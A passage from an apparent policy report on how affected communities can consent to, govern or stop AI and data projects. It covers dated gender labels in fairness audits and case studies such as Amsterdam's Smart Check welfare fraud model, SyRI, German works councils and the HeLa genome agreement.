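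Data-cleaning software can mistake these changes for errors. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, discuss Cleanlab, a tool that looks for mislabelled examples and assumes that each has one correct label. If the choices are male and female, a non-binary person has no correct label, and a trans person may have different correct labels at different times. Adding a "non-binary" option helps the first person but not the second. Quaresmini and Primiero propose giving every label a date and estimating:

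P(label *i* is wrong now, given that label *j* was correct *m* periods ago)

Once too much time had passed, someone would have to check the labels again. The idea is still theoretical and suits old datasets whose subjects nobody can contact. An agency that can write to its claimants should ask them whether they have changed gender instead of estimating the chance that they have.

A dated record for one invented claimant might look like this:

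| Field | Earlier entry | Current entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Man | Woman |
| Source | A clerk, from an identity document | The claimant |
| Valid from | 1 March 2021 | 1 June 2024 |
| Valid to | 31 May 2024 | No end date |
| Entered on | 1 March 2021 | 10 February 2025 |
| Permitted uses | Fairness audits only; hidden from caseworkers | Letters, phone calls and fairness audits |
| Claimant's rights | Correct or erase | Correct, end or erase |

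The source matters because the clerk's entry is an ascribed label and the claimant's is self-identified. The "entered on" date shows that for eight months she was living as a woman while the agency's file listed her as a man. If she says she was never a man, the agency should treat her statement as correcting the earlier entry, not as reporting a change in June 2024. An auditor might still need to know what the clerk wrote, but can record it as what the agency believed at the time.

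The choice of date can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 of 100 honest applicants in group A and 15 of 50 in group B. Ten people, eight of them wrongly flagged, later move from A to B.

| Labels used | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model scored them | 20 of 100 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 points |
| Current | 12 of 90 (13%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 25 points |

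The model did the same thing to the same people in both rows. The auditor should use the earlier labels to learn how it treated people whom the agency then recorded as A or B, and the current labels to learn what today's members of group B have been through. An agency that chooses between them after seeing the results could pick the 10-point gap, so it should name the date of the labels in advance or publish both results.

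The model wrongly flagged eight of the ten people who moved, which is the most worrying result and appears in neither row. The interval for that rate is about 49% to 94%, so the true rate is probably well above the rate in either group. Perhaps these people had begun using new names before they updated their records, and the model flagged the mismatch as fraud. An auditor can find this pattern only if the agency has kept the history.

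### How a history can out someone

The same history can reveal that a person is trans. Subtracting one row of the table from the other shows that ten people moved and that the model had flagged eight of them. If only one person in a small office had moved, the subtraction would reveal that she had changed group and whether the model had flagged her. Publishing both rows is therefore safe only when many people have moved.

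The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has faced this problem. Its central database keeps information about transgender customers, including any previous names and the dates they held them, according to a policy summary from DWP (2015). The UK Supreme Court's press summary of a 2017 case states that the department keeps the information for a person's lifetime and another 50 years and a day. The department said it did this because gender at birth affected state pensions and the history helped to detect fraud.

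By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, front-line staff could no longer see that someone had a gender recognition certificate. But they could still see any previous name, title or gender, and the court noted that they could readily infer the reason for any change unless the department added another layer of protection. The department did this by restricting access to the records of certain groups of customers. Foubister (2017) reports in *Case Comment* that the court unanimously dismissed the claimant's appeal.

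Given its reasons, the department doesn't need to show a former name to every caseworker who updates an address. A record that specifies permitted uses could show the old name only to the pensions team and include a date for deciding whether the team still needs it. Restrictions can also draw attention to the people they protect, so it helps to apply the same restriction to other customers, such as those hiding from a violent partner.

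Linking datasets can reveal that a person's recorded identity has changed, even if no single dataset shows the change. Flaxman and Keyes (2025), in *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*, simulated an attack on the 2010 and 2020 US censuses. The attacker uses published tables to reconstruct individual records, matches people across the two censuses, and looks for anyone whose recorded sex has changed. In a simulated Texas population, they assumed that 0.2% of the children under eight in 2010 were transgender and would have a different sex recorded in 2020. About 1,424 of these children would still live at the same address, which puts them at risk of being identified.

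| Protection for the published tables | Trans youth identified |
|---|---|
| None | 657 |
| Swapping 5% of records in both censuses | 605 |
| Swapping in 2010, then the system used for the real 2020 data | 194 |

Swapping, which exchanges some households' records between places, hardly helped. Flaxman and Keyes found that the newer system, which adds random noise to the published figures, gave as much protection against this attack as was possible. Even so, an agency that deletes a former gender from its own database can't remove it from tables already published.

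As a compromise, the invented agency could save only the totals from each audit and then delete the old labels. It would still know that the gap had been 10 points, but it could no longer find out what happened to the ten people who moved. It could ask for volunteers willing to let an auditor keep their histories. If a claimant wants her history erased, the agency should erase it unless a specific legal duty prevents this, because she bears the risk of exposure and the audit can be done without her data.

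### When the categories change

People can also end up in a new category without changing anything about themselves. Wang notes that the US census used the category "Mulatto" from 1850 until 1920, and that in 1997 officials split "Asian Pacific Islander" in two. In 2024 the federal government adopted standards with a separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom it had counted as white. A Lebanese American could therefore change groups between two audits while describing herself the same way.

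An agency that compares the two audits might think its treatment of white claimants had changed, when only the membership of the group had. To avoid this, the agency should record with each label which version of the list the person chose from. It can combine new categories to match the old ones, but it can't divide the old ones without asking people again. If it kept their original words, it may have to ask fewer of them.

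### Should anyone collect this data?

Some critics think better records would make things worse. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that analysts may end up studying race instead of racism. If a report finds that one group has more flagged applications, readers may ask what is wrong with the group rather than with the investigators. People can also begin to see themselves through the categories that institutions use, and change their behavior to fit or escape them.

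Surveillance is the more immediate danger. Governments and companies already watch marginalised groups more closely than others, often while promising them better services. Data can also be put to new uses. In 2019 the US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In 2020 it began using the tool to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic. People respond by disclosing less. Many users of the dating app Grindr stopped sharing their HIV status on it after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

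But leaving people uncounted can hurt them too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and cities left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. DWP's analysts found disparities by age, disability and nationality only because they had some way to tell which groups claimants belonged to.

The case for collecting labels is strongest when an agency has said what it will do if it finds a gap. Otherwise claimants take a risk and may get only a report in return. Claimants could also give their labels to an independent data steward instead of the agency. The agency would send its decisions to the steward, who would match them to the labels, return only totals, and delete the labels on an agreed date.

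This would keep the labels away from caseworkers, but a court or a government could still order the steward to hand them over, which can't happen if the labels are never collected. Where being trans or undocumented can lead to arrest or deportation, interviews run by a group that people trust are probably safer than any database. People facing that risk may reasonably prefer to stay uncounted, even though auditors will then learn less about how the system treats people like them.

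## Who can speak for a community that disagrees?

Someone who keeps her identity out of an agency's records to protect herself will probably also stay off the voter list for a council that represents people like her. The council could still consent to a dataset or model that affects her. Any collective veto has this problem, because some person or body must have the authority to refuse for the group, and they won't share every member's views.

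### Four ways to choose a representative body

| Body | Whom its decisions bind | How people can remove it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing government | Its citizens, and often outsiders on its territory | Elections, or another procedure in its constitution | People who share the culture but aren't citizens |
| Membership organisation | Its members, as far as its rules allow | Members vote out the leaders or leave | Everyone who never joined |
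| Elected council | Whoever its founding law or agreement covers | Voters replace members; whoever created it may abolish it | People who can't or don't vote |
| Random panel | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives its decision force | It dissolves after deciding, and a new panel can reconsider | People who decline the invitation, and small subgroups by chance |

A tribal nation already has authority over its citizens when a developer arrives, and often has courts that can settle who holds office. In September 2025, traditional chiefs of the Northern Cheyenne declared that they had removed eight elected council members. Turtle Talk's *Tribal Courts in Action* (2026) reports that the tribe's court held the declaration void, so the special election that followed couldn't create a lawful replacement council. If a developer had asked the replacement council for data, its permission would have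 been invalid.

A lawful government can also make decisions without consulting its citizens. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation has a fund for its citizens' benefit, built from oil and gas revenues. According to *Legal Dispute* (Barnett, 2026), a tribal appeals court ruled that sovereign immunity, which protects governments from many lawsuits, lets leaders invest the money without consulting members. The members who had sued didn't hear of the ruling for four months. The same immunity might stop a citizen from challenging a deal over her data.

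A membership organisation is easier to start. Speech researchers who stutter created StammerTalk, which invited anyone who identified as a stutterer to help build a collection of stuttered speech. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* that members wanted the collection made public and that speakers felt empowered by taking part. But the core team had designed the project without the speakers. Sheppard and colleagues also warn that Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, consists mainly of English speakers from richer countries. Táíwò's worry about elite capture applies to any group that recruits through professional networks.

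Elections let a wider group choose representatives, but many people don't vote. The First Peoples' Assembly of Victoria represents Aboriginal people in the Australian state and negotiated a treaty with its government. *New voices to shape Victoria’s Treaty future* (Brennan, 2026) reports that over 10,000 of 43,000 eligible people enrolled for the 2026 election and more than half of those voted, or roughly one eligible person in eight. South Australia's First Nations Voice advises the state's parliament. *‘Paid $97 a fortnight’* (InDaily, 2026) reports 3,504 votes from an estimated 32,000 enrolled Indigenous people, while *Liddle targets South Australian Voice following second low voter turnout* (Brennan, 2026) gives 3,308, so turnout was about 10–11%.

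People who didn't vote may still support these bodies, but low turnout gives opponents an argument for abolishing them. People outside the community can also abolish them. Victoria's conservative Coalition promised to abolish the Assembly if it won the state election, and it won on 28 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026). Aboriginal voters can choose the Assembly's members, but they are too small a minority of the state's electorate to ensure that it survives.

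Random selection reaches people who would never stand for election. Kyi and colleagues report that organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people to fill 30 to 200 seats. Organisers also exclude anyone with a personal interest in the matter. This is sensible when a panel judges a question for the whole public, but a strict version of the rule would exclude the people a veto is meant to protect. A random panel also gets its authority from resembling the group rather than from being chosen by it, as an elected council is. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes a long-running debate over how much such resemblance should count.

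### Groups with no institutions of their own

A people with its own government has rules about who belongs and who decides, but benefits claimants share little except dealing with the same agency. Someone who takes an advance may leave that group within weeks, when her regular payments start, long before an elected representative's term ends. Only the agency has a list of claimants, so a council would need its help to contact voters.

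Bisexual people have no such list, and making one would expose those who aren't out. *The Right to AI* proposes local AI councils, which would suit neighbourhoods better than scattered minorities. Bisexual people live everywhere, so a council's area would rarely have enough of them to elect a representative.

Scattered people can still organise. *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynamo, a website for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas for action. Two ideas became campaigns, one of which produced guidelines for academics who hire such workers. But the 470 volunteers had no authority to accept terms for the other workers on Mechanical Turk.

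Anonymous surveys can include queer people who aren't out. Sheppard and colleagues describe a project that plans several rounds of these surveys so that participants can agree on what they want from AI tools for mental health. Anonymity protects participants, but the surveys give them little influence over the tools that developers later build.

Some groups exist only in the data. Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, argued that geneticists can't get a group's permission in advance, because the groups they study don't match any body that could give it. Similarly, a fraud model might be unusually harsh on people who have moved twice and recently changed jobs. They have never met and don't know the model treats them alike, so an independent auditor could protect them better than a council could.

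A mixed body is probably best for claimants. The Premier of Victoria's *Gellung Warl To Represent First Peoples In Victoria* describes an Assembly with 21 general members from five regions and 13 seats reserved for Traditional Owner groups. A claimants' council could likewise combine seats for advice charities and disability groups with seats for current claimants drawn at random. The charities would provide continuity, and the claimants would know how the system works now.

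### Seventy for release, thirty against

Suppose 100 queer volunteers record conversations so that developers can test speech software. Seventy want to publish the recordings with labels for gender and sexuality, and thirty object because they fear exposure. Both positions are reasonable. Sheppard and colleagues note that publication could help people be "out and proud", but could also make the community easier to target.

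Existing projects have made different choices about access. The audit by Sheppard and colleagues covers two collections by queer researchers. MAGES, described earlier, vets everyone who asks for its recordings. A Palette of Transmasculine Voices has 20 speakers and is freely available, but it is intended for voice coaching rather than AI.

Under majority rule, the community would publish all 100 recordings. Voting is a fair way to decide what kind of speech to collect, but in this case the people who lose the vote bear most of the risk, and nobody can recall copies after release. Sheppard and colleagues would seek consensus on a project's goals and let each speaker withdraw her own data.

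A minority veto would protect the thirty, but the seventy would not get the public resource they want. The veto's effect depends on how many people it takes to block the resource. If one speaker could block it, and each of the 100 had an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies should put forward only recommendations with at least 75% support. With 70% for releasing the recordings and 30% against, neither release nor refusal would pass, so the outcome would depend on the default. The 30% would get their way if the recordings stay private until the group agrees to publish them, while the 70% would get theirs if the organisers may publish until the group agrees to stop them.

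In a larger group with the same split, a random panel could reverse the result by luck. A panel of 30 would have about a 28% chance of including the 23 supporters needed to reach 75%, even if nobody changed their mind. With 200 seats, the chance falls to about 7%. Organisers could reduce this risk by matching the panel to the group's views on privacy as well as its age and gender, as Kyi and colleagues propose.

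Whether releasing only the seventy consenting speakers' recordings would satisfy everyone depends on what the other thirty fear. If they fear that a colleague will recognise their voices, leaving out their recordings mostly works. The organisers would still have to remove any mention of them from the other conversations and be careful about publishing totals. If the organisers had announced four speakers from a small town and then released recordings of only three, neighbours might work out who the fourth was, and learn that she is queer and that she refused.

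If the thirty who refused fear software that guesses who is queer, leaving out their voices doesn't protect them from it. Suppose someone trains such software on the other seventy voices, and it flags 60% of queer speakers and 10% of others. It would flag about 18 of the thirty. If a company ran it on 1,000 callers, 50 of them queer, it would expose 30 queer callers and mislabel 95 others as queer.

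The partial release could also mislead developers, because people who are afraid of being identified may well speak differently in recordings from people who aren't. If a transcription program gets 10% of words wrong for the seventy and 20% for the thirty, its average error is 13%, but a test on the released recordings would show 10%.

A better compromise would be for a data steward to keep the recordings of everyone who agrees to private testing. Developers would send in their software, and the steward would run it and return only the error rates. Meta already restricts two of its speech datasets to testing, but anyone can download them, so it relies on users to comply. The seventy would lose their public collection for now, though any of them could still publish her own recordings. The group could release the collection later if the thirty changed their minds, but it could not undo a release.

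### People with several labels, or none they accept

Suppose one of the speakers also stutters. A group of people who stutter wants to make her recording public, and the queer group wants to keep it private. Each group could decide whether to publish its own label, so that the recording appears with "stutters" but without "queer". This works only if she agrees and nothing she says reveals that she is queer.

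Getting every group's approval becomes harder when a recording has more labels. If a recording falls under four groups, and each independently approves 80% of requests, all four would approve only 41% of them (0.8⁴). Asking only the groups whose labels the developer wants to use would be more practical, as long as each speaker keeps the right to refuse.

Some people reject a label that software may give them. A man who has had relationships with both men and women may not call himself bisexual. An organisation of bisexual people has no authority to consent for him, but a program that guesses sexuality could harm him. He should be able to challenge the program because it labels him, without first having to accept the label. Kyi and colleagues would let people opt out of being represented by an assembly. Opting out would keep his data out of a collection, but the program could still guess his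 sexuality.

### Two communities and one set of recordings

Sometimes whole communities disagree over the same material. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit founded by two non-Native men, recorded elders of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and made dictionaries and teaching materials. It registered the copyright in its own name, so tribal members need its permission even to use recordings of their relatives, according to *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article.

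Schafer (2024), in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*, reports that Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for recordings of his late grandmother, and one of the consortium's founders said he couldn't share them without a grant. Standing Rock banned the consortium in 2022 and resolved in 2024 to sue for the recordings. When the consortium complained to the state about Taken Alive and his wife, nine tribes, including Standing Rock, wrote in the couple's support. The Oglala Sioux Tribe didn't join them. It had previously supported the consortium, which works with three schools on its reservation.

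The speakers' own wishes complicate matters further. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in Standing Rock's tribal court, the Lakota Language Consortium argues that individual elders licensed their recordings for payment. It warns that the tribe's reading of its cultural resources law would require members to get the council's permission before selling a traditional story. The consortium also says it gave the tribe 12 recordings in 2022, with a permanent free licence.

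This is one side's case, but its warning about members' own work should be taken seriously. A tribe has a strong claim to decide whether outsiders may use its elders' recordings for something new, such as training a speech model, but a weaker claim to stop an elder from selling her own story. If Standing Rock could block every use of the materials, it could also take lessons away from Oglala children.

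One solution would let Standing Rock decide on new uses of recordings made there, give families copies, and let schools keep their existing materials. A dictionary that draws on speakers from several communities would need a joint committee. If the committee couldn't agree, existing uses could continue while new ones waited.

### The cost of taking part

Lupetti and colleagues write that participatory AI requires a lot of time, money and emotional labour, and ask who will sustain it once a project's funding ends. They don't measure how much it requires, but the size of some exercises gives a rough idea. A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members who meet for about 20 days to answer one set of questions. That is about 2,000 days of work, or eight years for one full-time employee.

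Repeated requests would multiply this work. Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies decide about a purpose, such as advertising, so that each company doesn't need its own assembly. But they want a new assembly, with new members, whenever the technology or the law changes. This spreads the work among more people, though each new group needs the technical briefings from the beginning, which can take from a day to a few months.

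Standing bodies have trouble keeping people too. The South Australian Voice pays local members a base rate of A$3,000 a year, and one member, Joy Makepeace, put her stipend at A$97 a fortnight. Between the 2024 and 2026 elections the number of candidates fell from 113 to 64, and six women won seats unopposed. Makepeace blamed low enrolment and misinformation about the Voice, so low pay may not explain the fall. The Electoral Commission of SA's *2026 SA First Nations Voice Election* also lists supplementary elections in two regions in 2025, a year after the first vote.

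Elections also cost money. InDaily reports a budget of over A$4 million for the Voice's two elections, which drew 6,252 votes in total, or about A$640 per vote. In Victoria, 17 newcomers joined the Assembly in 2026. New members can raise neglected concerns, but they may have to negotiate with company staff who know more about earlier promises than they do. Staggered terms and permanent staff would help preserve that knowledge within the representative body.

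### What payment and independent advice achieve

Payment mainly helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to take part. In San Francisco's Be The Jury pilot, which began in 2022, jurors with low and moderate incomes received $100 a day instead of the usual $15, and about four in five said they couldn't have served without it. These figures don't show whether the higher pay led to better decisions. Consent assemblies could likewise pay members and cover their travel and childcare, as Kyi and colleagues suggest.

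Payment does not make an agreement fair either. Some Lakota elders received up to $50 an hour, but the ten releases in the court record gave the consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use or publish the recordings. An independent lawyer could have asked that each family get a copy, or that new uses be limited.

Kyi and colleagues propose that independent legal and technical experts brief an assembly alongside the company. They cite research that members who deliberate together can see through attempts by powerful organisations to frame a question. They also cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of proposals received more than 90% agreement. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of advice, and members might agree because every expert told them the same thing.

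The practical case for advisers is stronger than the statistical one. Philadelphia's residents could write their own plans because they had their own paid planners, while the disability organisations had little legal expertise and ended up with contradictory licences. Claimants who want to challenge a fraud model would likewise need their own analyst. The developer or agency should pay the analyst through a fund it doesn't control, and the claimants should decide whom to hire and fire.

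## Where have affected people been able to stop a project?

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates in Amsterdam told the city to stop developing a real fraud model much like the invented agency's. The city stopped twenty months later, though mostly for other reasons. Elsewhere, people have halted or restricted projects through labour law, a seat on a committee, a public campaign, a lawsuit and control over medical records.

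### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at her home. Her payments may be late during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

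In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses, and marked any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

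Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, and had resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect, left out gender and nationality, and planned tests for bias. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

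The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare, opposed Smart Check. City staff presented the project to the council in autumn 2021 but failed to win its support, even after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

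According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, council members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They considered it disproportionate to process every applicant's data to catch a few irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody catches them early.

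The city removed year of birth and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued with the project. Removing year of birth dealt with the complaint about age, but the model would still score everyone who applied, and the council had no more control over it than before. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the council would probably never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but the objection about proportionality was a reasonable judgment about the project's likely benefits and drawbacks, and testing for bias would not have answered it.

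### Bias in one direction, then the other

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 analysts ran the first version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures:

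| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (the wrongful-flag rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That row divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people the model flagged correctly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Their wrongful-flag rate, which counts only applicants with nothing to investigate, was 1.7 times as high. The figures imply that only about 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, against 53 in 100 Dutch applicants, so the city's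 measure made the gap look smaller than it was for honest applicants. On the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse.

To correct the bias, analysts reweighted the past cases used in training. Cases worth investigating counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They weighted sound cases the opposite way. This removed most of the gap between the two groups.

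The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting also widened this difference. The city later said it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, might well have suggested checking this, but the council had withdrawn by then.

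City councillors first heard about the pilot in March 2023, shortly before it began. Over the following months, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, because investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the bias.

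De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the pilot work?

The city and the journalists disagree about how well Smart Check performed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, and that an investigation was barely more likely than before to find a problem.

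Both could be partly right if one measured the share of investigations that were needless and the other measured the number. Suppose caseworkers ordered 100 investigations, 52 of them needless, and the model led to 130, 65 of them needless. The needless share would have fallen from 52% to 50%, while the number of people needlessly investigated rose by 13. But Openresearch.amsterdam refers to the number of false positives, so this doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

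The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their code and the totals behind it, whereas the city's summary gives no figures. But their evidence has limits. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals, and some of the city's earlier results couldn't be reproduced exactly. It is also unclear how anyone could have compared the model directly with caseworkers, because Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot.

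City officials wrote in the public entry for Smart Check, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that the model is better than staff at identifying which applications deserve investigation. They wrote this before they had the pilot's results, and the claim is still there even though someone edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended.

### Did the Participation Council stop it?

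Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with a crucial role in developing Smart Check. The council got variables removed, and the politicians who ended the project shared some of its concerns. An entry for Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, even though the council advised against using it.

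The city stopped the project for more immediate reasons. The pilot had shown bias, and in early November 2023 the city's outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot with enormous bias. If the pilot had wrongly flagged people from every group at the same rate, the city would probably have continued, even though the Participation Council's objections about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong.

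The Participation Council lasted only a few more weeks. The city's executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The city government said an evaluation had found that the Participation Council wasn't functioning properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing in the decision connects the abolition to Smart Check. For the next year, claimants had no council of their own, and the city consulted organisations that represented them.

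Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for a successor council. It has six to twelve members, whom the city's executive appoints and can remove for poor performance or other serious reasons. The council can still only advise. When the executive asks for advice, the council has six weeks to respond and can take four more, after which the executive may ignore the answer. City staff explain policy to the members and draft the advice according to their wishes.

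Former members of the Participation Council can't join the new council. The city describes this as a term limit that gives other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone on the old council who had spent six months studying Smart Check. The executive must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, which gives the new council a clear right to consultation but no veto.

### A veto in German labour law

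German employees have a right much closer to a veto. They can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A scheduling tool that records how long each person takes over a task would normally need the council's agreement.

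If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. A court can order an employer to stop if it goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling. Works councils can also have a paid adviser, which Amsterdam's claimants lacked. Since a reform in 2021, the law has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

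A German blood donation service let the public post comments on its Facebook page, and some visitors complained about its staff. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the service needed its works council's agreement for the comment function, because posts about individual employees could be used to monitor them. The council couldn't use that ground to have the whole page taken down.

A works council lost a similar dispute over ChatGPT. The employer had allowed staff to use the chatbot through their private accounts, and the council asked the Hamburg labour court to make the employer block it. The court refused in January 2024 because the employer couldn't see what anyone typed and so wasn't monitoring staff.

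Works councils therefore have strong power, but only in a narrow set of cases. A bank's works council can hold up software that times its call-centre staff, but it can't use section 87 to refuse a credit model for mistreating borrowers. The right also exists only where employees have elected a council, and most small German firms don't have one. The council and the employer typically agree on limits, such as a ban on using the records to discipline individuals, and the employer then introduces the system.

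### Two seats for the Lacks family

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who was dying of cervical cancer, without her knowledge. The cells kept dividing, and laboratories around the world still use them under the name HeLa. In March 2013 researchers in Germany published the genome of a HeLa line without asking her family, although the sequence could also reveal information about her living descendants. After the family objected, the researchers removed it from public databases.

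The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then reached an agreement with the Lacks family in August 2013. Scientists who want the full genome must apply and describe their research, and a working group of six people, including two members of the family, reviews each application.

The Lacks family can't veto access to HeLa genome data. Family members hold two of the six seats on the group that reviews applications, and the group only advises a committee, with the NIH director making the final decision. But family members see every application and can raise objections before anyone gets the data. They had never asked for HeLa research to stop, so reviewing applications may have suited them better than a power to block everything.

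The agreement also has a gap, which its negotiators acknowledged. It binds only researchers with NIH funding, and the cells are easy to obtain, so a laboratory without that funding could sequence them again and publish the result. The arrangement depends partly on scientists' respect for the family, whose story was by then famous, and the head of the NIH might not have come to talk to a less well-known family.

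### A campaign in St Paul

In 2018 the city of St Paul in Minnesota, its public schools and the surrounding Ramsey County agreed to pool their data on children. They wanted to use predictive analytics to find those at risk of getting into trouble with the law, so that services could help them earlier. Parents and community groups feared that the system would mark Black children in particular as future criminals. They formed a coalition to stop what they called the "cradle to prison algorithm".

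The coalition had no vote, contract or licence to rely on. It held meetings and lobbied officials, and in early 2019 the partners dissolved the agreement before they had started using a scoring system.

Several things probably helped the campaign. The plan needed data from three public bodies, all run by elected politicians, and losing the support of any one would have damaged it. The partners had also spent relatively little. In Amsterdam, by contrast, staff had worked on Smart Check for about four years by the time the city had results from its pilot, and they wanted to continue. However, the outcome did not prevent the same three bodies from signing another agreement once the campaigners had moved on.

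### SyRI in court

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, searched for possible fraud by combining records on work, taxes, housing, debts, benefits and more. Public bodies could ask for an analysis of a whole neighbourhood. Vervloesem (2020) reports in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that residents might learn of the analysis only from a vaguely worded city bulletin. They could ask whether SyRI had flagged them, but not why.

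SyRI went into use in 2014 despite serious objections from the national data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation. In early 2018 a group of civil rights organisations sued the state. The government had kept its risk models secret, but during the case it gave some examples of what could raise suspicion. One was low water use, which might mean that a claimant was really living with someone else. Vervloesem points out that it might also mean the claimant lived frugally or had a broken meter.

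On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ordered an immediate halt to SyRI. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it was too opaque and had too few safeguards. The government didn't appeal.

The lawsuit took about two years and needed organisations with lawyers. Residents of the targeted neighbourhoods, who mostly had low incomes, would have struggled to bring it themselves, and many wouldn't have known there was anything to challenge. By the time the court ruled, SyRI had been available for more than five years. Public bodies had completed only two projects with it, and a newspaper investigation found that it hadn't detected any new fraud.

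The judgment was binding on the government, unlike the advice its officials had received. But a government with a majority in parliament can change a law that a court has found inadequate. An earlier system, Waterproof, was found to break privacy rules in 2007, and the government responded by creating a legal basis for SyRI. In April 2020, less than three months after losing the SyRI case, the government introduced a broader bill on sharing data between public bodies, which critics called "Super SyRI". Parliament passed a version of it in 2024.

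### England's doctors and the Foresight model

Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* explains that researchers at two London universities trained it on over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from the records of about 57 million people. The records had no names attached, and both the records and the model stayed on NHS England's secure servers. King's College London announced the project on 7 May 2025 in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

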